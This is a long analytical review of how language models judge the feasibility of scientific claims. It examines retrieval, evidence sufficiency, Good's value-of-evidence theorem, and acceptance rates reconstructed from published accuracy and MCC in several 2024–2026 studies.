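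With the date-limited search, the three models score within three points of each other, but they seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini resembles system A. It scores only 71% even when given the source paper, so much of its trouble must lie in reading the evidence. The other two, which almost always reach the right verdict when given the paper, are closer to system B. A better search still might not help them much, because some results can't be foreseen from earlier work, and nobody has measured how well a human expert would do with the earlier papers alone. The gap of 25 to 29 points therefore combines evidence the search missed with evidence that was not yet in the literature. In a pilot by Jansen and colleagues, allowing up to five rounds of searching with different queries did not appear to help.

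GPT-4o-mini also did better with passages from an unrestricted search than with the whole source paper, perhaps because the decisive sentence is harder to find in a long document. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar split between models in scientific fact-checking. Qwen3-32B, an open model, rejected 77% of false claims when given selected passages and 73% when given the full study, while GPT-5 did best with the full study. That comparison includes only false claims, so a model could also score higher just by rejecting more claims, whether true or false.

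These results depend on the date limit working. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions and found that pages with major later information got through for 71% of them. For 41%, a page directly revealed the answer. Some of this happened because site owners had updated old pages. An index of papers should leak less than the open web, although authors revise preprints too. o4-mini's score rose from 71% to 90% when it searched without the limit, which suggests that the filter kept out most of the decisive text. The source paper could also have been in a model's training data, but Jansen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff.

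### What the search changed

The date-limited search barely changed accuracy, but the acceptance rates show that it changed a great many verdicts. The last two columns of the table below give discrimination and threshold, calculated from the published rates with the earlier formulas.

| | Feasible claims accepted | Infeasible claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, claim only | 58% | 25% | 0.9 | +0.24 |
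| GPT-4o-mini, with search | 82% | 45% | 1.0 | -0.39 |
| o4-mini, claim only | 71% | 30% | 1.1 | -0.01 |
| o4-mini, with search | 60% | 18% | 1.2 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, claim only | 87% | 44% | 1.3 | -0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with search | 64% | 23% | 1.1 | +0.19 |

Adding the search lowered Sonnet's accuracy on true claims from 87% to 64% and raised its accuracy on false ones from 56% to 77%. At least 22% of its verdicts, nearly 1,000 of the 4,400, must have changed, but the new errors and the corrections almost cancelled out. The search also made o4-mini stricter and GPT-4o-mini much more lenient. These shifts are far too large to be due to chance. Jansen and colleagues mention that some models do better on true claims and others on false ones, but they don't discuss how the search changed that balance.

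The stricter models may have counted the lack of a confirming passage against a claim, even though earlier papers seldom report a new result. Some evaluations require this. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the label "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that lack substantive support. That rule is sensible for statements about scientific consensus, but a judge that applied it to *Matter-of-Fact* would reject many true claims just because they were new. GPT-4o-mini may have made the opposite mistake and taken passages on the same topic as support. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Giving the models 20 passages from unrelated papers would be a useful control, because if the thresholds moved just as far, the content of the passages could hardly be the reason.

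The change in threshold matters to anyone using the judge as a filter. In an appendix, Jansen and colleagues imagine a system that generates hypotheses of which 1% are true. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, o4-mini with search would pass 60 of the 100 true ones and 1,782 false ones, which cuts the number of experiments by about 80%. Without search, o4-mini has the same accuracy but would pass 71 true hypotheses and 2,970 false ones. Adding search would therefore avoid about 1,200 experiments but miss 11 more true hypotheses.

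A stricter threshold for accepting claims might have achieved nearly the same result as the search. If the bell-curve assumption behind d′ holds, o4-mini without search could have cut its acceptance of infeasible claims to 18% and still accepted about 56% of the feasible ones, against 60% with the search. By the same calculation, Sonnet would have accepted 70% of the feasible claims without the search, against 64% with it. The search also raised the cost per 1,000 claims from $15 to $27 for o4-mini and from $44 to $76 for Sonnet.

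### Is the retrieved text enough?

A passage can be on the right topic without settling the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definitive answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label texts as sufficient or not, and its labels were 93% accurate on 115 hand-labelled cases. They then compared how models answered general-knowledge questions with each kind of text.

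Models of that period correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Many of these answers probably came from memory. Others could be luck, especially on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. A feasibility verdict is also a choice between two answers, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model had the information it needed.

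Retrieved text also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without a search and 52% with one, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text does answer some questions. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Models also differ in how much evidence they require to reach a verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several open models identical evidence for 300 real-world claims. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a version with 27 billion judged only 156 correctly. The larger model was slightly more accurate when it did reach a verdict, at 81% against 75%, but it answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with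 93 for the smaller one. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the crime and the sentence but not the names. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one answered "not enough information", which is arguably the more literal reading of its instructions.

The usual standard for sufficient evidence is too demanding for judging feasibility. Earlier papers rarely settle whether an untested claim will hold, so a judge that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would almost always decline. A laboratory needs a probability that reflects how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

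In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 assigned a higher probability to a supported hypothesis than to an unsupported one about three times in four. But their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, judged by the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome). They were generally too low.

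Most of this failure comes from the decision step. Rescaling the models' probabilities afterward, without changing their order, brought calibration close to that of a model trained for the task. The test is also a little unfair to the models, because exactly half the hypotheses are true by design and a biologist might reasonably expect far fewer. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

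### When the text contradicts what the model knows

A search can also return text that conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that depend to different degrees on memory and supplied text. It found that in every kind of task except those that needed no knowledge, models did worse when they had to contradict their own knowledge. A model judging feasibility can't always favor the text or always favor its training. It should follow a new paper that overturns an old belief, but if the paper is wrong, the old belief may be the better guide.

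*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore measures two abilities separately. Persistence means keeping a correct belief when the evidence is misleading, and correction means giving up a wrong belief when the evidence is accurate. Models that did well from memory alone were not reliably good at weighing memory against evidence. *Matter-of-Fact* gives a rough idea of how many helpful and harmful changes a total score can combine. The search led Sonnet to reject at least 460 infeasible claims that it would otherwise have accepted, but also at least 500 feasible ones. The published scores don't show how many of these wrong rejections came from misleading passages and how many from finding nothing useful.

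A model's verdict can also come from memory even when it seems to come from the passages. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the 9-billion-parameter model still gave a decisive verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 27 of those were correct. The larger model gave a decisive verdict on 21 and was right on 17. Both results are well above guessing, so the models were probably drawing on their training or on how plausible the claim sounded.

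A more elaborate version of the system, in which some model calls propose quotations as evidence and another audits them, did no better at spotting irrelevant text. It rejected the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals because a passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the automatic quotation check.

### Tracing the errors in a working system

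In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the same group (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) ran 293 general claims through a complete fact-checker, consisting of a search system and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and saved every passage that the model received. They first searched small collections that contained only relevant evidence. The model received all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the fact-checker still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. In 56 of those cases, the model had all the evidence it needed.

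Some of these errors fall outside the six steps. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 33 claims for which it had complete evidence. In 15 cases the model itself did not give a verdict, but in the other 18 a safety rule in the surrounding software overrode the model's verdict. One rule required an extra check whenever a claim reported what somebody had said. The software applied it to the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb.

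The researchers then searched the full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy on the claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia dataset, fell from 81% to 62%. Correct verdicts on the 66 claims with evidence fell only from 57 to 56, even though the search returned the full evidence for 54 of them instead of 65. Almost all of the loss came from the 34 claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 24 to 6. For many of these claims, the small collection had nothing on the subject. In the full collection, the search found pages on the subject and the model treated them as decisive. A better search would not have prevented most of these errors, though some of the verdicts may be right if the people who labelled the claims overlooked a page.

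Letting an agent choose its own searches also brought no clear gain in accuracy, though it used 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one. The claims are not scientific and the model is small, so the proportions may not carry over to feasibility judgements. The researchers had also used the same claims while developing the system.

### The case for end-to-end tests

A final score is still useful to a funder or a military analyst, who will use the whole system and needs to know above all how often it is right. Costello and colleagues therefore built *SFBench* to compare complete systems, regardless of how they work internally.

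Scoring the search and the model separately can also give a misleading picture of how accurate they are together. On FEVER, Pavlíček and colleagues found that a simple keyword search delivered the complete evidence for 11 fewer claims than a more sophisticated search, yet the system was no less accurate with the keyword search (66% against 62%, a difference small enough to be noise). The model may have known the answers already, or found support in passages that the annotators had not marked. A strict model might also compensate for a search that returns a lot of loosely related text, which testing either one alone would not show.

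An end-to-end score is therefore the right basis for choosing a system, but it doesn't help much with repairing one. It also applies only to the combination of model and search that was tested, so a new model or a larger index requires a new test. Saving the passages behind each verdict takes little effort and helps evaluators locate errors. But the passages show only what the model received, so evaluators still can't tell whether different evidence would have changed the verdict.

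## What happens when the evaluator chooses the evidence?

To find out whether different evidence would change a model's verdict, an evaluator has to control what the model sees. To interpret the results, the evaluator needs a standard for how a good judge would respond, and decision theory provides one.

### Why more evidence shouldn't hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based only on, say, the jockey. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that anyone who can look at free evidence before choosing, and who uses it correctly, can expect to do at least as well as by choosing without it. Torsell (2024) reconstructs the argument in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds earlier versions of it in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper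 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose a judge earns one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, so that its expected score is its expected accuracy. If it doesn't look at the evidence, it must settle on a single verdict whatever the evidence would have shown. If it looks first, it can pick the better verdict for each possible result, and it is free to stick with its original one. Writing v for the verdict and e for each thing the evidence might show,

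Σₑ maxᵥ P(v is right and e) ≥ maxᵥ Σₑ P(v is right and e).

The left side is the expected accuracy after looking, and the right side is the expected accuracy without looking. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that looking brings a strict gain whenever the evidence has some chance of changing the decision.

The theorem's guarantee holds on average. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a racing tip can be worth hearing and still mislead the person who hears it. We therefore learn little about a judge from one wrong verdict after it reads good evidence, but lower accuracy over hundreds of claims suggests that one of the theorem's conditions does not hold.

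### When the guarantee fails

Some of the conditions are easy to meet in a test. Getting the evidence must not take money or time, or mean missing other opportunities. Looking at the evidence must also not change the facts. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Reading a published result doesn't change the result.

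The judge must also revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best option. Language models may well fail to do this, and a controlled test largely serves to find out whether they do. The probabilities in Good's proof are the judge's own, so a judge that misunderstands how evidence relates to truth can expect to gain from reading the evidence but become less accurate in practice.

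A less obvious condition is that the judge knows what evidence it has. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock face whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on "even" and loses, because 53 is odd. The observer loses in the same way at every position, and would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work this way. But a language model that receives half a list of experiments, without being told that the other half is missing, has a related problem, because it can't distinguish results that nobody obtained from results that the evaluator removed.

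How the evidence was chosen also matters. Schwarz notes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that a person who learns a fact also learns that they know it, and this can matter in itself, as when a plot summary spoils a crime novel. In an evaluation, the evaluator's choice to show the judge a particular result can also be informative. Suppose five outcomes exist for a claim, each pointing the right way 80% of the time, and the evaluator shows the judge a favourable one whenever there is one. About 67% of false claims will have at least one favourable outcome, so seeing one should raise the judge's belief in the claim from 50% to only about 60%. A favourable outcome picked at random should raise it to 80%.

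### A worked example

Suppose a judge starts with a 50% probability that a claim is feasible, then sees outcomes picked at random. Each outcome independently has an 80% chance of correctly indicating whether the claim is feasible. A favourable outcome is four times as likely for a feasible claim as for an infeasible one, so it multiplies the odds of feasibility by four, while an unfavourable outcome divides them by four.

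| Outcomes seen | Expected accuracy | Confidence if all of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.9% |

With three outcomes, the judge follows the majority, so it is right when all three support the correct verdict (51.2% of the time) or exactly two do (38.4%). The second outcome changes how confident the judge should be but doesn't improve accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it and leaves the judge guessing.

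A single outcome may not improve the accuracy of a judge that is already confident. If the judge starts out 90% confident that a claim is feasible, one unfavourable result lowers its confidence to about 69%. It still answers "feasible", so its accuracy stays at 90%. Accuracy doesn't fall in any of these cases. Removing some of the outcomes can reduce the judge's gain in accuracy, but should never make it less accurate than it would be with no outcomes at all.

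The figures for several outcomes are correct only if the outcomes are independent. If three outcomes all came from the same measurement, accuracy would stay at 80%, but a judge that treated them as independent would be 98.5% confident whenever they agreed.

Recent models do make this mistake. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) kept a medical claim fixed and varied the report added to the initial evidence. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the initial evidence came from a trial called STRIVE. The added report was either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of the two was independent of the first report, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts. When asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration all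 five times.

GPT-5.5 did the same for the other two claims in the original set that tested this point. On each of two later claims, telling the model to group reports by trial reduced the error from four calls in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. The repeated calls used identical inputs, so the finding rests on a handful of claims. But it shows that a model can recognise that two pieces of evidence are related and fail to use this in its verdict.

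### Experiments without results

An experiment description covers what researchers tested and measured, but not what they found, so it is usually little evidence of whether a claim is true. Mohammadi and colleagues built their test around the difference between descriptions and outcomes. One claim they took from *Matter-of-Fact* is that substituting a little germanium into LaRu₃Si₂ raises its transition temperature, below which it superconducts, from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. The source paper found no such rise, so the claim is infeasible. The table paraphrases what a model would see in each of the four conditions and shows how a careful judge should respond.

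| Condition | Evidence shown | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | None | Relies on prior knowledge |
| With experiments | Researchers made samples with different amounts of germanium and measured their resistivity, magnetisation and specific heat | Changes its belief little or not at all |
| With outcomes | The transition temperature does not rise with added germanium | Rejects the claim |
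| With both | All of the above | Rejects the claim |

The researchers would have made the same samples and taken the same measurements whether or not germanium helped. A description of that work is therefore equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so in the terms of the worked example it multiplies the odds by one. *Matter-of-Fact* nearly guarantees this, because the true and false claims in each pair are based on the same experiments.

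A description can sometimes hint that a claim has been altered. If the claim concerned a sample with 7% germanium and the description showed that the researchers had stopped at 5%, an attentive judge might suspect that the number had been changed. Such a clue should improve accuracy. A careful judge that knows how the test works should therefore do no worse with the descriptions than without them, whether they are uninformative or slightly informative.

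Once a model sees the outcomes, however, the task is close to claim verification, because the labels rest on those same results. Seeing them very likely helps, since o4-mini was almost always right when Jansen and colleagues gave it the source paper. The more informative conditions are those in which a model sees only descriptions or only part of the evidence.

### How the experiment worked

Mohammadi and colleagues released their study in April 2026 and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing. The study covers 615 items and five models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. Newer models from the same companies have since overtaken both.

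For each claim, a language model read the claim and the source paper and extracted the evidence most relevant to judging feasibility. It could list at most ten experiments and five outcomes, each in one or two sentences. It was told to include the direction of each result and any important limitation, and to use only evidence that the paper reported. The model under test then received the claim with the experiments, the outcomes, both or neither, and had to answer "feasible" or "infeasible" with a short explanation.

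The researchers also removed half of the evidence at random, so a model might see five of ten experiment descriptions, or two of four outcomes. Random removal is sensible because the selection doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. There are seven settings in total: the claim alone, which is the shared starting point, and the claim with either half or all of the experiments, the outcomes, or both.

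They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds and combined the results. They set the models' temperature low so that their answers would vary less, and used the same prompt template across datasets within each model family. Where the developer had documented a model's knowledge cutoff, they used papers published after it to reduce the chance that the model had already seen the answer.

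The extraction seems to have worked reasonably well. The paper presents five examples from a manual audit, which checked whether the extracted text included the main evidence (coverage) and added nothing unsupported (precision). All five passed on coverage and four passed on precision. The extraction that failed, for a claim about quantum chemistry algorithms, included conclusions that went beyond the claim. These examples are illustrative, so they don't give an error rate for the whole set.

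The claims came from two datasets. *Matter-of-Fact* was designed for feasibility judgements, while *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (2024) describes the other, REASONS, as a test of whether models can identify the paper that a sentence cites. REASONS contains 12,723 citation sentences from 3,944 papers in 12 subject categories, and links each sentence to the cited paper's title, authors, abstract and identifier. Mohammadi and colleagues treat it as a source of feasible and infeasible labels, although those fields concern attribution. As with SciFact, citation sentences are a poor source of false claims, so the *Matter-of-Fact* results are easier to interpret.

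### What the models did

On *Matter-of-Fact*, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy was 0.67 when it saw only the claim, 0.53 when it also saw all the experiment descriptions, and 0.48 when it saw half of them. Guessing would score about 0.50 if feasible and infeasible claims were equally common, as they are in the full dataset. So text that should have made almost no difference removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. The 14-point drop is probably too large to be chance, but the further five-point drop may be chance.

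GPT-5.1's accuracy hardly changed when it received the same kind of descriptions. This is the desired result, but accuracy would also stay the same if the model ignored the added text. Its verdicts might also have changed in both directions, with the changes cancelling out, as happened when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given search results.

Averaged over the five models, descriptions alone were the least reliable kind of evidence on *Matter-of-Fact*, especially when half of them were missing. Accuracy was more stable when the evidence included outcomes. On REASONS, added evidence generally helped, though more in some conditions than in others. The harm from descriptions varies with the model and the dataset, so it isn't a general effect of showing a model more text. Gemini's sharp fall was not typical.

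### Three explanations and a rival

Mohammadi and colleagues offer three explanations for the losses. Models may match on topic, so that a description mentioning germanium and LaRu₃Si₂ seems to support the claim simply because it concerns the same material. They may fail to check whether the evidence tests the claim, for instance whether anyone varied the germanium content and measured the transition temperature. They may also treat a few surviving details as a full account when they should become less certain.

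The design comes closest to testing overcommitment. By removing half of the evidence, the researchers showed that a model can do worse with some of the evidence than with none. But they didn't measure how confident the model was, because the verdict had to be "feasible" or "infeasible", so a hesitant wrong guess counted the same as a confident one. If they had asked for a probability, they could have seen whether Gemini was sure of its wrong answers or had moved towards 50%.

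The other two explanations are inferences from the pattern of scores. An evaluator could test topic matching by giving the model real experiments on the same material that have no bearing on the claim, and comparing their effect with that of experiments on an unrelated material. The evaluator could test whether models check relevance by changing one detail of a useful outcome, replacing the samples' transition temperature with their density, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The study varied the amount of evidence and whether it included results, but not its relevance.

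The wording of the prompt could instead explain why Gemini's accuracy fell towards 50%. The published template, which is for the condition with both kinds of evidence, instructs the model to base its decision on the evidence provided. If that evidence is insufficient or conflicting, the model must choose the best-supported label and mention its uncertainty in the explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues say they kept the task instructions consistent, so the descriptions-only condition probably used similar wording. A model that followed it literally would ignore its prior knowledge of superconductors and judge only from a list of measurements with no results. Its accuracy would then fall towards 50% even if it recognized that the list was insufficient to judge the claims.

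On this account, Gemini was following a poor instruction, and GPT-5.1 did better because it continued to use its own knowledge. One simple test would be to repeat the descriptions-only condition with a prompt that says the results are missing and asks the model to use all its knowledge. If Gemini's accuracy returned to about 0.67, the instruction would be the main problem.

A more charitable reading is that the models may treat the existence of an experiment as mild evidence for the claim behind it. This is reasonable outside a benchmark, because scientists seldom run detailed experiments on ideas they consider hopeless, and papers tend to report successes. But half of the claims in *Matter-of-Fact* are deliberately false, so a model that did this there would accept too many of them. The acceptance rates can help to check whether this happens.

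The paper concludes that current models treat feasibility as "surface-level classification rather than as evidence-conditioned judgment". That is too strong. Seeing experimental outcomes generally improved the models' accuracy, so their verdicts must have depended to some extent on the content of the evidence. The results better support the narrower claim that some models of this generation became less accurate when given experiments without results.

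### What the study leaves open

Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested a small set of commercial models and no open ones. Some source papers may have circulated earlier as preprints or summaries, and developers don't fully disclose their training data, so the date filter reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that models memorised the answers. The yes-or-no labels also can't represent claims that hold only under certain conditions.

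The random removal was also coarse, using only three levels (none, half and all), and it ignored which outcomes mattered most. In the germanium example, one outcome settles the claim. If a model scores 67% without that sentence and 100% with it, and the sentence survives half of the time, the model should average about 84%. A lower average would suggest that the leftover fragments lowered the score, while an average near 84% would mean only that the decisive sentence was sometimes missing. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest an extension that keeps only the most decisive outcomes, which would help to distinguish these cases.

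The extracting model had both the claim and the full paper, including the results, when it chose which experiments to describe. It could therefore have picked different experiments for a true claim than for its false counterpart, a problem not listed among the limitations. An evaluator could avoid this by extracting one set of descriptions per paper before writing any claims, then using that set for both claims in each pair.

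### A later test in biology

No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest later experiment is an October 2026 study in which Igoe and colleagues asked models for the probability of a biological hypothesis. In one part, they showed each model the same evidence in the same order, going from 0 to 16 items one at a time, and recorded the probability at each step. Every item paired an experiment with its result, so the study doesn't test the effect of descriptions of experiments without their results. But it directly measures how far each item moved a model's belief, which Mohammadi and colleagues could only infer from changes in accuracy.

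On average, every model tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave more probability to the correct answer as the evidence accumulated. Supporting results raised the probability the models gave a claim, refuting results lowered it, and inconclusive results had little effect. This fits the finding that outcomes are the more dependable kind of evidence, and counts against the idea that models take anything on the right topic as support.

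The size of the changes was less satisfactory. Igoe and colleagues compared each model's changes in log-odds with the changes that the truth of the hypotheses justified. A ratio of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower ratio means the model overreacted. The ratios ran from 0.13 for an untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning to 0.89 for a version trained on the task, with the commercial models in between. At 0.13, a model that went from 50% to 80% should have gone only to about 54%.

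Part of the apparent overreaction is noise. Most of the models gave a probability that could vary between attempts, which makes the ratio look lower than it is. But a trained classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input still had a ratio of only 0.41. Overreaction to individual results therefore seems real, which is the best evidence so far for something like the overcommitment that Mohammadi and colleagues proposed.

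The models also had trouble judging relevance. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by their relevance to each hypothesis. A model trained on the task followed this ranking most closely, but its correlation with the ranking was only between 0.18 and 0.37. For hypotheses about how a drug affects a gene, all the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs with the same mechanism. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome than to specific measurements.

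If a model is consistent, the combined effect of one supporting and one refuting result on its log-odds should equal the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3 model, the combined effect differed from the sum by enough to change the odds by a factor of nearly six. Training reduced that factor to less than 1.3. A judge as inconsistent as the untrained model doesn't meet the conditions of Good's theorem, so extra evidence may lower its accuracy even when every item is genuine and relevant.

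## Do those results show misused evidence or a habit of answering "feasible"?

A model that misreads experiment descriptions can have the same accuracy as one that takes any description as a reason to say "feasible", but their acceptance rates would differ. Mohammadi and colleagues don't publish acceptance rates, but they give accuracy and MCC for every condition, which together narrow the rates down fairly well. The averages, acceptance rates and error margins below are calculated here from the paper's results table, which rounds to two decimals, so they are approximate.

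### What the averages show

These are the means over the five models on *Matter-of-Fact*, with all of the evidence of each kind shown.

| Condition | Mean accuracy | Mean MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| With experiments | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| With outcomes | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| With both | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Descriptions alone lowered both measures. Outcomes raised accuracy by less than one point but lowered MCC by about 0.06. Their effect on accuracy also varied by model. GPT-4o gained four points, Gemini-2.5-Flash two and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast one, while GPT-5.1 lost two and Gemini-2.5-Pro one. These results only weakly support the abstract's statement that outcomes "tend to improve accuracy beyond what internal knowledge alone provides".

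### Recovering the acceptance rates

Let A be a model's accuracy, F its acceptance rate on feasible claims, I its rate on infeasible claims, and m the share of all claims it accepts. If exactly half of the claims are feasible, then m is the average of F and I, and

F − I = 2A − 1 and MCC = (F − I) / (2√[m(1 − m)]).

Solving for m gives

m = ½ ± ½√(1 − [(2A − 1)/MCC]²), with F = m + (A − ½) and I = m − (A − ½).

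The ± is there because a lenient judge and its strict mirror image have the same accuracy and MCC. On REASONS, the study's other dataset, the five models accepted between 84% and 98% of the claims with the same prompts and experiment descriptions, so the lenient solution is much more likely.

When GPT-4o saw the experiments, its accuracy was 0.55 and its MCC 0.26. The formula gives m = 0.96, F = 1.01 and I = 0.91, so GPT-4o accepted nearly every feasible claim and rejected only about one infeasible claim in ten. An acceptance rate of 101% is impossible, and rounding doesn't fully explain it, so the assumption of an even split is probably slightly wrong.

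Another result also suggests that the set is not evenly split. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy with half of the descriptions was 0.48, but its MCC was +0.11. On an evenly split set, accuracy below 0.50 gives a negative MCC. A judge that accepts almost everything has an accuracy close to the share of feasible claims, so that share may be slightly below 48%. The full *Matter-of-Fact* test set is balanced, but a subset filtered by date may not be. The table therefore gives the rates for an even split and for a set with 46% feasible claims. Each cell shows the percentage of claims accepted when the judge sees only the claim, then when it also sees all the experiment descriptions.

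| Model | Feasible (even split) | Infeasible (even split) | Feasible (46% feasible) | Infeasible (46% feasible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 → 91 | 58 → 51 | 90 → 87 | 50 → 44 |
| GPT-4o | 99 → 100 | 79 → 91 | 95 → 98 | 70 → 81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96 → 100 | 62 → 94 | 93 → 92 | 55 → 81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99 → 100 | 71 → 86 | 95 → 95 | 63 → 75 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 93 → 97 | 63 → 83 | 87 → 89 | 54 → 70 |

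On either assumption, all five models leaned towards "feasible" before they saw any evidence. The descriptions made four of them lean further that way and made GPT-5.1 slightly stricter. The initial leaning is plausible, since GPT-4o-mini leaned similarly when Jansen and colleagues tested it without solved examples.

The rates also explain why accuracy and MCC give different results for the effect of showing outcomes. On a set split evenly between feasible and infeasible claims, MCC for a given accuracy is lowest when a judge accepts half of the claims, and it rises as the share accepted moves away from half. At an accuracy of 0.66, the lowest possible MCC is 0.32. Four of the five models had an accuracy of 0.66 and an MCC of 0.33 when they saw the outcomes. They accepted roughly 78% of feasible claims and 46% of infeasible ones. Their MCC fell mainly because they leaned less heavily towards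 "feasible", not because they made more mistakes.

### A lower threshold or weaker discrimination?

A model that accepts more infeasible claims may have become readier to answer "feasible", worse at telling feasible claims from infeasible ones, or both. Determining which happened here requires the share of feasible claims, which the paper doesn't report.

If 46% of the claims are feasible, GPT-4o's discrimination (d′) stays at about 1.1 when it sees the descriptions, so a lower threshold for answering "feasible" explains its whole loss. But d′ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 1.3 to 1.0 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 1.0 to 0.7 for Grok. If the claims are evenly split, d′ doesn't change for Flash, and it falls by only about 0.2 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok. These values are uncertain because small differences in rates near 100% change d′ a lot. The four counts behind any one result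 (feasible and infeasible claims accepted and rejected) would resolve most of this uncertainty.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern and did publish the rates. In the experiment, 14 models judged whether a given answer to a question about an image was correct, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. A plain explanation cut the average rejection rate from 42% to 30% for wrong answers and from 23% to 13% for correct ones. Accuracy fell by less than two points. The models clearly became more willing to accept answers, but their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change.

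In control tests by Cai and colleagues, generic text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 much stricter. Added text therefore made these judges more lenient only when it fit the answer. An experiment description doesn't argue for the claim, but it names the same materials and measurements. If it affects judges in the same way, a description borrowed from another materials paper should lower acceptance. The behaviour of the 2025 models may not carry over to their successors, since newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

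A general tendency to say yes is a less likely cause. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) rephrased neutral questions about legal texts as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five models, including GPT-4o, then chose the "no" side more often, and they also tended to answer "no" when asked whether they disagreed. Models are too lenient in some other judging tasks. *OSReward* (2026), which tests models as judges of whether a software agent completed its task, reports about three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and about two for the strongest judges. Those judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. Whether a model leans toward yes or no seems to depend on the task and the accompanying text.

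In the feasibility study, the instruction to choose the best-supported label when the evidence is insufficient may add to the models' leaning toward "feasible". A list of relevant measurements with no results contains nothing against the claim, so "feasible" can look better supported. A model that guessed at random would have accepted about half of the claims, but four of these models accepted most of them.

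A tester could check this by adding solved examples here, since they made GPT-4o-mini much stricter. If the descriptions still lowered accuracy, the threshold for answering "feasible" would be a less convincing explanation. Asking for probabilities before and after the evidence, as Igoe and colleagues did in biology, would also separate a model's initial leaning from its response to the evidence.

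### Why REASONS can't settle the question

Mohammadi and colleagues describe REASONS as a "positive-feasibility" setting, in which cited literature supports every claim. A judge that always answers "feasible" would therefore be 100% accurate. The published scores confirm that the infeasible class is empty or nearly so. With no infeasible claims, macro-F1 can't exceed 0.50, because the F1 for the missing class is zero. It should equal A/(1 + A), where A is accuracy. GPT-5.1's claim-only accuracy of 0.84 gives 0.46, which is the reported value. MCC is undefined when one class is empty, and the paper reports none for this dataset.

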